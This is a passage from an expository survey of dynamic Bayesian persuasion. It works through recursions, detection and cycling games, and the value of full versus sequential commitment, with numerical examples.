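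V(s) = max over obedient x of Σ x(θ, a) × [r^A(s, θ, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)],

where γ is the principal's discount factor and the inner sum runs over the next states s′. In each state he solves a one-period persuasion problem, with the value of where each action leads added to his payoff.

Suppose a driver can take the ring road or go through the centre. The ring road is clear with probability 0.4. She gains 1 on it if it is clear, loses 1 if it is jammed, and gets 0 through the centre. A navigation app can get her to take the ring road with any probability from 0 to 0.8. To reach 0.8, it recommends the ring road whenever it is clear and two-thirds of the time when it is jammed. If the app earns 1 today when she goes through the centre, it should still get her to take the ring road with probability 0.8 whenever its discounted future value is more than 1 higher after she takes the ring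 road than after she goes through the centre.

Gan and colleagues find V with a linear program, which optimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. The program minimises a weighted sum of the values V(s), requiring each V(s) to be at least as large as the payoff from every obedient x in that state. There are infinitely many constraints, one for each x, but the ellipsoid algorithm can still solve the program in polynomial time if it has a fast way to find a violated constraint. The most violated constraint in a given state can be found by solving a small linear program that maximises a linear function of x over the obedient distributions. Gan and colleagues also use duality to replace the infinite list of constraints with a finite one, which gives a single program of manageable size.

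Tests of the method used randomly generated problems with ten states, ten actions and ten parameter values. When the players' payoffs were unrelated or positively related, optimal advice earned the principal nearly as much as choosing the actions himself. The gap was larger when their interests conflicted. Randomly drawn payoffs may also overstate how well persuasion works.

*Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (Iyer, Xu and Zu, 2023) drops the fresh parameters and studies a state that is hidden from the receivers, who are myopic, arrive in succession, and change the state through their actions. For example, drivers' choices of where to wait alter the shortage of cars across a city. The principal sees the state and privately recommends an action to each receiver to maximize the long-run average payoff.

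The difficulty of the principal's problem depends on what the receivers know about the past. If they see the full history, a receiver's prior depends only on the last state and action, and a linear program finds the best plan. If they see none of it, they base their prior on how often each state occurs in the long run. The principal's advice affects those frequencies, but a linear program can still find the best plan, and his best advice depends only on the current state.

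The difficult cases lie in between, such as a driver who dropped off a passenger in a district an hour ago and remembers how busy it was. Iyer and colleagues show that the principal's payoff rises as the receivers' information gets older. It is not clear that a best plan exists, and if the principal uses only a fixed length of history, his problem is no longer linear and grows exponentially with the delay. But when the information is old enough, a simple plan that ignores history is obedient and earns him nearly as much as if the receivers knew nothing about the past.

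### Why the threshold may move

The customers in the breakdown example stop renting at a belief of 0.5, whatever the principal plans to disclose later. A receiver who cares about the future would not use a fixed threshold. In Farhadi and Teneketzis's detection problem, the receiver's penalty is 1 for declaring a breakdown before it happens and c for each period she delays after it happens.

Suppose c = 0.2, the system breaks down with probability 0.2 per period, and there is no deadline. Let b be the receiver's belief that it has already broken down. If she declares now, her expected loss is 1 − b. If she waits one period and then declares, her expected loss is 0.2b from the delay plus 0.8(1 − b) from a possible false alarm. If she will receive no further information, waiting is better only while b is below 0.5.

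If the principal will reveal the state from the next period on, the receiver can wait without risking a false alarm. Her expected loss is then only 0.2b, so waiting is better until b reaches 0.83. With a belief of 0.7, for example, she would wait in this case but declare a breakdown in the other.

Farhadi and Teneketzis show that the receiver's optimal thresholds change over time and depend on the principal's plan. His best plan also changes. He stays silent until a certain date, sends one partly informative signal, and reveals everything afterwards. Gan and colleagues' method also fails when the receiver is far-sighted, because what she will obey in one state depends on what she expects to learn in the others. They prove that even approximating the best plan is then NP-hard.

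## Equilibrium when both players look ahead

A far-sighted receiver chooses her actions partly by predicting what the principal will tell her later, and what he will want to tell her depends on how she will respond. Tang and Subramanian solve for both players' strategies together by backward induction, which is possible because in the signal-picking game strategies do not affect the shared belief.

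### The recursion, line by line

As before, μ is the shared belief before a period's signal and ν is the belief after it. Let f_t(ν, u) be the belief at the start of the next period if the receiver takes action u. V_t^A(μ) and V_t^B(μ) are the total payoffs that the principal and the receiver can expect from period t onwards, before he chooses his experiment. After the last period there is nothing left to earn, so both are zero. For each period from T back to 1, the recursion has five lines:

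1. For every belief ν and action u, compute what the action is worth to each player: q_t^i(ν, u) = Σ ν(x) r_t^i(x, u) + V_{t+1}^i(f_t(ν, u)), where i is A or B and the sum runs over all states x.
2. Find the receiver's best actions at ν, the ones that maximise q_t^B(ν, u). Call the maximum v_t^B(ν).
3. If several actions tie, pick the one the principal likes best. Call his payoff from it v_t^A(ν).
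4. Take the concave closure of v_t^A. This is V_t^A. For every μ, record a split into posteriors that attains it.
5. Average v_t^B over those same posteriors. This is V_t^B.

In equilibrium, the principal runs an experiment that produces the recorded split, and the receiver takes the action picked in line 3.

The receiver's concern for the future enters through the term V_{t+1}^B in line 1. Without it, she would be myopic and the recursion would be a finite version of Ely's. Line 5 would then be unnecessary, because nobody's choices would depend on what she expects to earn later. A far-sighted receiver can predict the split that the principal will choose for his own benefit, and line 5 is needed because that split determines how much she gains by reaching the next period.

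Line 3 ensures that the principal has a best experiment. If the judge in the courtroom example acquitted at a belief of exactly 0.5, the prosecutor could always do better by aiming for a belief slightly closer to 0.5, such as 0.5001 instead of 0.501, so no investigation would be best. When actions tie for the receiver, she loses nothing by choosing the one the principal prefers.

Tang and Subramanian also allow the receiver to quit. For any action that ends the game, the future term in line 1 is zero.

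### Two periods of the detection game

The quickest-detection game comes from Farhadi and Teneketzis, but here the principal commits to only one experiment at a time and does not see the state. The state changes permanently with probability 0.2 per period. The receiver loses 1 for a false alarm, as before, but now loses only 0.1 for each period of undetected change. The game ends when she declares a change, and the principal earns 1 for every period she waits. Let b now be the probability that no change has occurred.

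In the last period, the receiver's expected loss is 0.1(1 − b) if she waits and b if she declares, so she waits if b is at least 1/11, or about 0.091. The principal's payoff is 1 at those beliefs and 0 at lower ones. Its concave closure is 11b for b up to 1/11 and 1 above that. If b is below 1/11, the principal splits it into 0 and 1/11, as the prosecutor split the judge's prior. Like the judge, the receiver gains nothing from the split.

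In the period before, declaring still costs her b. If she waits, she pays 0.1(1 − b) on average today, and the belief falls to 0.8b. Suppose that is still high enough for her to wait again. The last period then costs her 0.1(1 − 0.8b), which brings the total to 0.2 − 0.18b. This is no more than b if b is at least 0.2 ÷ 1.18 = 10/59, or about 0.169. At that threshold, the belief in the last period is 8/59, or about 0.136, so she does indeed wait again. (If the belief were going to fall below 1/11, her total cost from waiting today would be 0.1 + 0.7b, which is more than b at such low beliefs.)

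The principal therefore earns 2 if the belief is at least 10/59 and nothing otherwise. If the belief is 0.1, he splits it into 0, with probability 0.41, and 10/59, with probability 0.59. To do this, he runs an experiment that reports a change with probability 0.41 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.456, if one has happened, and never reports a change if none has. If the receiver hears a report, she declares the change and the game ends. If not, she waits in both periods, and the principal tells her nothing more. His expected payoff is 0.59 × 2 = 1.18.

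A myopic receiver would be easier to persuade to wait. She would apply the threshold of 1/11 in both periods, so at a belief of 0.1 she would wait today without any information from the principal. The belief would then fall to 0.08, and the principal could get her to wait again with probability 0.88, for an expected total of 1.88 periods of waiting. The far-sighted receiver is harder to persuade because she considers that waiting today exposes her to another period of possible costs.

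### The detection game with more periods

Tang and Subramanian ran the recursion on a computer for this game with up to 14 periods. The same steps by hand give the following numbers:

| Periods left | She waits if b is at least | Principal's payoff from b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.169 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.241 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 0.309 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 0.333 | 1.37 |

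The threshold is higher when more periods remain. Tang and Subramanian explain that a receiver near the end can avoid any risk of a false alarm by waiting until the game is over, with only a small penalty for the delay. With many periods left, that penalty is large.

With five or more periods left, the threshold is 1/3, the same as for a receiver who expects no further information. The calculation is the one that gave 0.5 when each period of delay reduced her payoff by 0.2. The thresholds are the same because the principal's experiments have no value to the receiver in any period of this game. Below the threshold, he always splits her belief between certainty of a change and the point at which she is indifferent. Above it, he has no reason to tell her anything. She foresees this, so expecting later experiments never makes her more willing to wait. A principal with full commitment, like the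 one in Farhadi and Teneketzis's model, could make her more willing to wait by promising more useful information.

The principal still gains a lot from his experiments. Suppose the game is very long and both players know at the start that no change has happened. The receiver waits through the first five periods without news. After that, the principal reveals just enough to hold her belief at 1/3 whenever he reports no change. On average, she waits 9.9 periods, compared with only 5 if she learned of the change as soon as it happened.

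### Why a solution always exists

The recursion could fail in two ways. There might be no split that attains the concave closure, or the splits might change from one belief to the next in a way that makes the receiver's value jump, which would cause problems one period earlier. Tang and Subramanian rule out both by proving that all the V functions are continuous and piecewise linear, which means that one can divide the set of beliefs into finitely many flat-sided pieces, with the function linear on each. When there are two states, the graph of each V function is an unbroken line with finitely many bends, like the one that rises to 1 at a belief of 1/11 and is flat afterwards.

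The proof works backwards from the last period, after which the V functions are zero and therefore piecewise linear. Suppose the V functions for period t + 1 are also piecewise linear. The next belief f_t(ν, u) is linear in ν because the action reveals nothing about the state, so the V functions evaluated at that belief are piecewise linear in ν. The current payoff in line 1 is also linear in ν, so q_t^A and q_t^B are continuous and piecewise linear.

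The principal's payoff v_t^A is harder to handle because it can jump where the receiver switches from one action to another. In the two-period example, it jumped from 0 to 2 at 10/59. To deal with these jumps, we can divide the set of beliefs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, a single action is best for the receiver, and the principal's payoff from that action is linear.

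Any belief inside a region can be split into the region's corners. The receiver's best action inside the region is still among her best at the corners, because her payoffs are continuous. She breaks ties in the principal's favour, so at each corner he earns at least as much as that action would give him. He therefore loses nothing on average by splitting the belief, and can restrict himself to posteriors from a finite list of corners. In the two-period example, he needs only 0, 10/59 and 1.

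When the list of corners is finite, the concave closure is the lowest concave surface that lies on or above the principal's payoff at every corner. It consists of finitely many flat pieces, and its height at any belief is the highest average payoff the principal can achieve there.

Projecting the outlines of the panels onto the set of beliefs below divides that set into pieces. If necessary, one can cut these further to get a triangulation. With two states, beliefs lie on a line, and a triangulation divides it into intervals. With three states, beliefs form a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and a triangulation divides it into smaller triangles that meet only at corners or along whole edges. With more states, the pieces are simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles.

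Each belief in a triangle is a weighted average of its three corners in exactly one way, and the principal splits the belief into those corners with those weights. He therefore never needs more signals than there are states. Line 5 averages the receiver's payoffs at the corners with the same weights. Neighbouring triangles share whole edges, so their averages agree there, and her value is continuous and piecewise linear. This completes the step from period t + 1 to period t, so the recursion has a solution in every game of this kind.

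Comparable methods for games with privately informed players may have no solution. Tang and Subramanian attribute the difference mainly to the fact that beliefs in their game do not depend on the players' strategies. They do not say how quickly the number of pieces grows with the number of periods, and they ran the method only on games with two states.

### Why a longer memory does not help

In this equilibrium, each player bases each decision only on the current belief. Tang and Subramanian hold one player's strategy fixed and examine the other's problem to show that neither could do better by remembering more.

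Suppose the principal follows his belief-based strategy. If the receiver holds belief ν and takes action u, her expected payoff today depends only on ν and u. The belief then moves to f_t(ν, u), and the triangulation for the next period determines how the principal will split it, so the distribution of her next posterior also depends only on ν and u. She therefore faces a Markov decision process with her belief as the state. In such a process, some strategy that depends only on the current state does at least as well as every strategy that uses the history. The recursion computes such a strategy, because line 2 is the Bellman equation of her problem.

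The principal's problem has the same form. His "state" is the belief μ at the start of the period, and his "action" is the experiment. If the receiver follows the strategy given by the recursion, the principal's payoff from an experiment is the average of v_t^A over the posteriors it produces. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that the most he can get is the value at μ of the concave closure of v_t^A.

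*Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (2024) studies when players can rely on a summary of what they know. It requires a strategy based on compressed information to be a best response among all strategies, including those that use a player's full memory.

However, the argument shows only that a player can safely ignore the past if the other player does too. If the principal's experiments depended on whether the receiver had cooperated three periods ago, the receiver would need to remember it as well. The theorem does not rule out equilibria of this kind, so it identifies only some of the game's perfect Bayesian equilibria.

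### A game that cycles

The second game that Tang and Subramanian computed has two states, and the system switches between them with probability 0.2 each period. The receiver can either guess the current state or wait. Guessing ends the game and earns her 1 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. Each period she waits reduces her payoff by 0.15 and again earns the principal 1. The strategies in this game repeat every four periods, whereas those in the detection game seemed to settle down as the end moved further away.

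Let b be the belief in one of the two states. In the last period, the receiver always guesses, since waiting would only lower her payoff by 0.15. The principal earns nothing in that period, whatever he discloses. Suppose he reveals the state. Her guess is then certain to be right, so she expects to earn 1 in the last period.

One period earlier, waiting is therefore worth 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 to her. An immediate guess is right with probability b or 1 − b, whichever is larger. She waits if neither exceeds 0.85. The principal now wants to keep her uncertain, and if her belief is between 0.15 and 0.85, he tells her nothing useful. Moving back another period, she can expect only 0.85 from the next one, so waiting is worth 0.70. Each further step takes off another 0.15:

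| Periods left | What waiting is worth to her at b = 0.5 | She waits if b is between | Principal's payoff at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | (never) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 and 0.85 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.40 | (never) | 0 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.15 and 0.85 | 1 |

With five periods left, waiting is worth 0.40 to the receiver, while even a blind guess is worth 0.5. She guesses at once whatever the principal does, so he is indifferent, as he was in the last period. If he again reveals the state, the cycle repeats. At a belief of 0.5, he earns 3 with four periods left but nothing with five, because he can't promise to reveal the state soon enough to make waiting worthwhile.

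The cycle also depends on what the principal does when he is indifferent. Suppose he discloses nothing at those times. In the last period, the receiver must then guess from her belief alone. One period earlier, waiting at b = 0.5 is worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, which is less than guessing at once, and waiting is no better than guessing at other beliefs. She therefore doesn't wait in that period, which leaves the principal indifferent there too. If he always stays silent, the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so she never waits. This solution satisfies the recursion, as the cycle does. With four periods to go and a belief of 0.5, the principal earns 3 in the cycle and 0 in the equilibrium without disclosure.

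Indifference is also why the principal's splits must fit together. Suppose that in the last period he reveals the state if b is above 0.35 and otherwise says nothing. This is optimal because he is indifferent between all policies in that period. A belief of 0.25 becomes 0.35 by the next period, so one period earlier the receiver waits if b is slightly above 0.25 but not if it is exactly 0.25. If b is 0.1, the principal would like to split it into 0 and a belief just above 0.25, and the closer to 0.25 the better, so he has no best experiment. Using a single triangulation for all beliefs avoids this problem because it keeps the receiver's value continuous in b.

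*Messaging Strategies for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems* (Sun and Nayyar, 2025) studies a related problem, in which a principal looks for the best messaging plan that makes the receivers respond in a prescribed way. The method also works backwards in time. If a late period has several optimal solutions, the choice among them changes what far-sighted receivers expect, and a bad choice can leave an earlier period with no solution, even though the whole problem has one.

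Sun and Nayyar also show that working backwards can miss the best plan even when there are no ties. In their example, a receiver earns 4 if she stays out of a project. If she joins, the principal earns 100, and conditions then turn out good or bad with equal probability. She then decides whether to invest. Investing earns the principal 20 in either case, while the receiver gains 10 in good conditions and loses 5 in bad ones.

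If the principal says nothing about the conditions, the receiver invests and expects 2.5, while he earns 20. If he reveals them, she invests only half the time and expects 5, while he earns 10. Once she has joined, he therefore prefers to say nothing. She foresees this and stays out, since 2.5 is less than 4, and he earns nothing. A plan that reveals the conditions would get her to join and earn him 110. The backward method therefore gives the wrong answer for a principal who can commit to such a plan, but the right one for a principal who commits to a single experiment at a time, because he would not reveal the conditions when the time came.

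### An extra public observation

In many applications, the players also get news that the principal does not control, such as weekly hospital admissions in an epidemic. Tang and Subramanian say that their result does not immediately extend to games with such public, noisy observations of the state. Their proof relies on the next belief being linear in the current one. That linearity fails here, as it does when the receiver sees her own payoffs.

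For instance, suppose a public sensor in the detection game is correct 80 per cent of the time. If the belief that no change has occurred is b, the sensor reports "no change" with probability 0.2 + 0.6b. The belief after that report is 0.8b ÷ (0.2 + 0.6b), which is a nonlinear function of b.

But the obstacle is smaller than it looks. What matters in line 1 is the expected value of the next period, so each possible belief counts in proportion to its probability. In the last period, the principal's value was 11 times the belief, up to a belief of 1/11. If the belief after a "no change" report is in that range, the report contributes

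(0.2 + 0.6b) × 11 × 0.8b ÷ (0.2 + 0.6b) = 8.8b

to his expected value. The probability of the report cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule, and the result is linear in b. If the belief ends up above 1/11, where his value is 1, the report contributes 0.2 + 0.6b, which is also linear.

Control theorists have long known this for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which a single decision-maker sees a system only through noisy observations. *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (2013) credits Smallwood and Sondik (1973) with proving that each backward step keeps the value function piecewise linear and convex. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) states the theorem for any finite number of steps.

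The cancellation works for any piecewise linear function, so it applies even if the values in the signal-picking game are not convex. If a public observation has finitely many possible outcomes, q_t^A and q_t^B stay piecewise linear, and the rest of the existence proof should apply as before. The observation must be public because if only the receiver saw it, she would know more than the principal, and the two would no longer share a belief.

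### Two receivers

The difficulty is more serious with several receivers. Line 2 then requires finding an equilibrium among the receivers, each of whom responds to what the others do, instead of one person's best action. If the receivers must randomise in that equilibrium, the probabilities they use can vary nonlinearly with the belief.

Tang and Subramanian give an example with two receivers, here called Bea and Carl, who each choose 1 or 2. Let p be the shared belief that the system is in state 1. Bea earns 1 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Carl earns nothing if they match. If they differ, his expected payoff is 1 + p if Bea chooses 1, or 1 if she chooses 2. The principal's expected payoff is p if Bea chooses 1, or 0 if she chooses 2.

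Neither Bea nor Carl can settle on a fixed choice, because she wants to match him and he wants to avoid matching her. In the only equilibrium, each randomises to make the other indifferent. Carl picks each option half the time. Bea picks 1 with the probability x that makes Carl's two options equally good, so x(1 + p) = 1 − x and x = 1/(2 + p). The principal's expected payoff is therefore p/(2 + p).

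This function is strictly concave. It is 0 at p = 0, 0.2 at p = 0.5 and 1/3 at p = 1, so at 0.5 it lies above the straight line between the two ends, which has height 1/6 there. The principal therefore does best by disclosing nothing, and his value is p/(2 + p), which is not piecewise linear. He still has a best experiment in that period, but the proof for the period before assumes that later values are piecewise linear. Allowing correlated equilibrium, in which the two players can coordinate their random choices, leads to the same curve. The example shows that the proof fails, but it leaves open whether such games always have a belief-based equilibrium.

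Sun and Nayyar change the problem to handle several receivers. Their principal sends each receiver a private message from a fixed, finite set, and the problem specifies how he wants them to respond, for example by all following his recommendations. The method solves a linear program for each possible public history, so it does not need to describe a value at every possible belief. However, it may find no solution, and the number of histories grows very quickly.

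When the receivers are myopic, the method finds the best plan, and it can often group together histories that lead to the same belief. Sun and Nayyar test this on an example with ten drivers who choose each day between a safe route and a risky one whose condition tends to persist from day to day. Everyone knows yesterday's condition, but only the principal knows today's. He wants to maximise the drivers' total payoff, which falls when they crowd onto the same route. The belief depends only on yesterday's condition, so two linear programs per day are enough.

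On the first day, the principal sends four drivers to the risky route if it is in bad condition and eight if it is in good condition, the best possible division in each case. The day after the route is good, drivers expect it to be good again with probability 0.9, so fewer are willing to stay off it. The principal then has to send at least five drivers there even if it is bad, and nine or ten if it is good.

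### Games without a last period

The recursion starts from the last period, so it does not apply to a game that never ends. Tang and Subramanian list the infinite-horizon case first among their open problems, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have solved it for the signal-picking game.

With a myopic receiver, one can solve the infinite-horizon problem by starting from any guess of the value function and applying Ely's equation repeatedly until the guesses converge. This can fail when the receiver is far-sighted. In the cycling game, the values repeat the same four-period pattern however far back one goes. The value function may also no longer be piecewise linear. *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* notes that even for a single decision-maker, the infinite-horizon value function is convex but not necessarily piecewise linear.

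There may also be more equilibria. If the cycling game went on forever, both the four-period cycle and permanent silence would still be equilibria. With no final period to count back from, the players could begin at any point in the cycle. At a belief of 0.5, the principal could expect 0, 1, 2 or 3, depending only on what the players expect of each other.

Several papers study related problems. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* has an infinite horizon, but its principal cannot commit and the receiver's actions do not affect the state. It also uses a looser equilibrium concept, which allows arbitrarily small departures from optimal play and does not require players to act optimally after every history. Gu and Zhang (2026), in *On Information Controls*, develop a general theory of choosing information over time, motivated by problems such as that of an insider who limits his use of what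 he knows to reduce his legal risk. Their theory covers one decision-maker and a finite horizon, and they leave persuasion games for later work.

The closest match is *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020), which studies a salesperson trying to convince a buyer that a product suits him, with no deadline. As in the signal-picking game, the salesperson can commit only to her current pitch, and both see how it turns out. But whether the product suits the buyer never changes, he acts only once, and information arrives gradually. Each moment of pitching also subtracts from both players' payoffs, so the buyer must decide whether to keep listening.

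Che and colleagues look for equilibria in which both players' choices depend only on the current belief, and they find a wide range. In one, no persuasion takes place. The buyer expects to learn too little to justify listening, so he decides immediately. Facing a buyer about to leave, the salesperson would choose the pitch most likely to close the sale at once, and that pitch is so uninformative that the buyer is right not to wait for it.

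In other equilibria, the buyer expects to learn enough and keeps listening. If the salesperson stopped providing information, the buyer would wait for her to resume rather than buy, so she has nothing to gain by stopping. As the cost of pitching and listening approaches zero, these equilibria can come close to Kamenica and Gentzkow's best outcome for the salesperson, to full disclosure, or to anything in between.

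## What it is worth to commit for the whole horizon

The salesperson in the last model can commit only to her current pitch, so she has to take the buyer's expectations about her later pitches as given. A principal with full commitment can shape those expectations from the start, by promising to disclose more in a later period than he will want to by then, or by threatening to disclose less. How much he gains from this depends on the game, and in the detection game he gains nothing.

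### A threat to withhold information

Tang and Subramanian use a two-stage example to show what a threat can do. At each stage the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever happened before, and the principal can observe it. The receiver has four actions. Actions a and b suit state 0, while c and d suit state 1. An action that does not suit the state costs each player 1,000. Suitable actions pay as follows:

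| Suitable action | Principal, stage 1 | Receiver, stage 1 | Each player, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or c | 1 | 500 | 1 |
| b or d | 1.01 | 1 | 1.01 |

If the principal reveals the state at both stages, the receiver chooses a or c at stage 1 and b or d at stage 2. She earns 501.01 in total and he earns 2.01. He would earn another 0.01 if she also chose b or d at stage 1, but no experiment at that stage can persuade her to. Action b suits the same state as a but pays her 499 less, so she prefers a whatever she believes about the state, and d compares with c in the same way.

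With full commitment, he can announce that he will reveal the state at stage 2 only if she chose b or d at stage 1. Obeying costs her 499. If she disobeys, she has to guess at stage 2, which earns her (1.01 − 1,000) ÷ 2, or about −499.5, instead of 1.01. Losing the information would therefore cost her about 500.5, so she obeys. The principal gains 0.01 and she loses 499. (Tang and Subramanian have her choose a or c at stage 2, although b and d pay 0.01 more. The threat works either way.)

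Under sequential commitment, the principal's threat to stay silent fails. The players' payoffs are identical at stage 2, so silence would lower his payoff as much as hers. The receiver knows he will therefore reveal the state, so she takes her 500. A belief-based strategy could not make his silence depend on what she did at stage 1, because the belief at the start of stage 2 is one half regardless.

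Li and Lin study a repeated problem in which the principal can likewise punish the receiver by leaving her uninformed. They prove that the principal always does at least as well as he would by repeating the best one-period experiment, since he can still choose to do that, and that in some cases he does strictly better.

### A promise to tell the truth later

Farhadi and Teneketzis solve the detection game for a principal with full commitment. Before the game starts, he announces how his messages will depend on the state, which he observes. The payoffs are the same as before, with c as the receiver's cost for each period of undetected change.

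The principal can restrict himself to two messages, "wait" and "declare", as long as the receiver finds it best to follow them. If she declares after some history, her expected loss is the probability that no change has happened yet. If she waits, it is c times the probability that a change has happened, plus her expected future loss. Obedience requires the recommended choice to have the lower expected loss. She only needs to consider departing from the recommendations once and following them afterwards, because if no single departure lowers her expected loss, no series of departures does either.

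Over ten periods this gives 2,046 obedience conditions, one for each possible sequence of messages. Only 20 of them matter, because the game ends the first time she obeys a "declare". But each of those 20 depends on the principal's rules for earlier and later periods, so he has to choose the whole plan at once.

Farhadi and Teneketzis simplify the problem in three steps, first discarding details that cannot matter. Recommendations made after the receiver has ignored more than one "declare" affect neither player, and the principal loses nothing by ignoring when the change happened and looking only at the current state and his past messages. With ten periods, these simplifications leave him 110 probabilities to choose instead of 10,240.

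They show that the principal should always recommend waiting if no change has happened, because neither player wants a false alarm. A "declare" message then proves that the change has happened, so the receiver always obeys it. The principal only has to choose the probability of hiding a change in each period.

The last step shows that he should hide changes as early as possible. Let G_t be the probability that no change has happened by period t, and let H_t be the probability that one has happened but she is still waiting. His payoff is the sum of all the G_t and H_t. She obeys a "wait" in period t if

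c × (H_t + H_{t+1} + … + H_T) ≤ G_t.

The left side is the loss she expects from delays from then on, and the right side is the risk of a false alarm if she declares now. If he hides changes a little more in an early period and a little less in a later one, keeping the sum of the H_t fixed, his payoff stays the same. The conditions for the periods in between become easier to satisfy, because they include only hidden changes that are still to come.

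The best plan therefore has a threshold period n. Before n, he always recommends waiting, so she learns nothing. In period n, he hides a change with some probability h, and after that he never hides one. His payoff is

(n − 1) + h(1 − G_n) + G_n + G_{n+1} + … + G_T.

She always waits in the first n − 1 periods. In period n, she waits if no change has happened or if he hides it. After that, she waits only while no change has happened. To find n and h, the algorithm lengthens the silence until one of the obedience conditions holds with equality. Farhadi and Teneketzis prove that the first condition to do so is always the one for the period in which she would have declared a change without any information. The horizon affects the plan only if the game ends before the threshold.

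In the long detection game from the previous section, the receiver would wait for five periods without information. The principal's promise to disclose later keeps her waiting through nine silent periods. The principal then hides a change with probability 0.28 in the tenth period and tells the truth from the eleventh on.

Farhadi and Teneketzis use the term "patience enhancement" for the extra time she waits before the threshold. With a delay cost of 0.1, it was at least one period for 57 per cent of the combinations of prior and change probability, and at least ten periods for about 3 per cent.

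They also compared their plan with permanent silence, full disclosure, and the best plan that uses the same disclosure probabilities in every period. The comparison covered 50 periods, with a prior of 0.9 on no change and a change probability of 0.3. At a delay cost of 0.06, the optimal plan earned the principal 60.5 per cent more than the best of these three simpler plans. The advantage shrank to 5.4 per cent at a delay cost of 1, where the receiver is too impatient for any plan to delay her much.

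### The same payoff without the promise

A principal with sequential commitment would choose none of these three plans. The two-period game from the previous section, with G_1 = 0.1, G_2 = 0.08 and a delay cost of 0.1, allows a direct comparison.

Under full commitment, the principal can stay silent in period 1 and still hide some changes in period 2. The obedience condition for period 1 is 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.92h) ≤ 0.1, so h can be at most 5/46, or about 0.11. The condition for period 2 would allow a much larger h. With h = 5/46, the principal's payoff is 1 + 0.92 × 5/46 + 0.08 = 1.18.

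The principal with sequential commitment also earned 1.18, but he disclosed information in the opposite order:

| | Full commitment | Sequential commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he reveals a change in period 1, if one has happened | 0 | 0.46 |
| Chance that she waits in period 1 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Chance that she waits in period 2 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Principal's payoff | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Receiver's expected cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |

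The plan in the first column needs full commitment. Once the receiver has waited through period 1, the principal would rather run the experiment that gets her to wait again with probability 0.88. If she expected him to do that, she would declare at the start, because her belief of 0.1 is below the threshold of 10/59.

Neither paper compares the two payoffs, but a short calculation explains why they are equal. Whenever she waits, either no change has happened yet or one has happened and she does not know. The expected number of periods of the first kind is at most G_1 + … + G_T. Each period of the second kind costs her c, so their expected number is at most her total expected cost divided by c. She can always ignore the principal, so her cost cannot exceed C, the lowest cost she could achieve with no information. Whatever he can commit to, his payoff is therefore at most

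G_1 + … + G_T + C ÷ c.

In the two-period game, she would declare at once if she had no information, so C is 0.1 and the limit is 0.18 + 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1.18.

Sequential commitment reaches this limit because the principal's experiments never cause a false alarm and, as the previous section explained, never benefit the receiver. This holds for every prior, change probability, positive delay cost and finite horizon, so full commitment never raises the principal's payoff in this game. In the long game, for example, the receiver waits 9.9 periods on average under either form of commitment.

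The formula also reproduces Farhadi and Teneketzis's largest gain. At a delay cost of 0.06, it gives 8.03 periods, 60.5 per cent more than the 5 under permanent silence. A principal who committed to only one experiment at a time would get the same 8.03. His gain over the simpler plans comes from adjusting his disclosures over time, which does not require committing for the whole horizon.

### When a long commitment pays

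The calculation relied on a fixed ratio between the principal's gain and the receiver's loss. In every period, hiding a change gives the principal 1 and lowers the receiver's payoff by 0.1, so the principal doesn't care when he hides changes.

Suppose instead that the principal values her waiting in period 2 half as much as in period 1. Full commitment then gives him 1 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 1.09, while sequential commitment gives him 0.59 × 1.5, or about 0.89. If he values period 2 twice as much as period 1, both give him 1.77. Promising disclosure in period 2 induces her to wait in period 1 but reduces her waiting in period 2, so the promise helps him when he puts relatively little weight on period 2.

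The same is true when the receiver acts repeatedly. Suppose the prosecutor brings two unrelated cases before the same judge, each with a prior of 0.3 on guilt. The prosecutor values a conviction in the first case twice as much as one in the second, while the judge cares equally about both verdicts. With sequential commitment, the prosecutor runs the usual investigation each time and earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.6 = 1.8.

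With full commitment, he can make the first investigation less informative, so that it returns "guilty" for six defendants in seven and a "guilty" result leaves her belief in guilt at only 0.35. Convicting at that belief lowers her chance of a correct verdict by 0.3 compared with acquitting. To offset this, he promises to uncover the whole truth in the second case if she convicts in the first, which raises her chance of a correct verdict in the second by 0.3. Otherwise, he runs the usual investigation in the second case. His payoff rises to about 2.06, and she does as well as before.

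If the two convictions are worth the same to him, this deal earns him the same as before. If the second is worth more, he would like to do the reverse and tell the judge the truth today in return for a lenient standard of proof tomorrow. His own commitment can't achieve this, because the judge would have to keep the promise.

In Tang and Subramanian's example, the principal gains from commitment for another reason. At stage 2 he wants to tell the receiver everything, which is worth about 500.5 to her, so he can influence her at stage 1 by threatening to withhold this information. He can't do this in the detection game because his later experiments are worth nothing to her.

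The value of commitment also depends on when the principal can run experiments. In the repairable-machine example, the manufacturer gained from a promise, but he could test the machine only in period 2. If he promises no more than he needs to, he reveals about half of all faults in that period and gets 2.74 expected runs. If he can also test the machine in period 1, he can split the operator's belief of 0.6 into 0 and 0.70. At 0.70 she is just willing to run the machine in all three periods, and at 0 she repairs it and then runs it twice. This gives him 2.86 expected runs without any promise, and full commitment could not give him more with these tests.

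### Replacing a promise with early information

Early information can replace a promise in many other problems where the receiver waits and then makes one irreversible decision. *Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2022) studies a platform that wants to keep a user's attention. In one example, the user must choose between two options and initially believes that the second is right with probability 1/3. She loses 1 if she chooses wrongly and 1/9 for each period of attention. Choosing at once would give her an expected loss of 1/3, so she will wait at most three periods to learn the truth.

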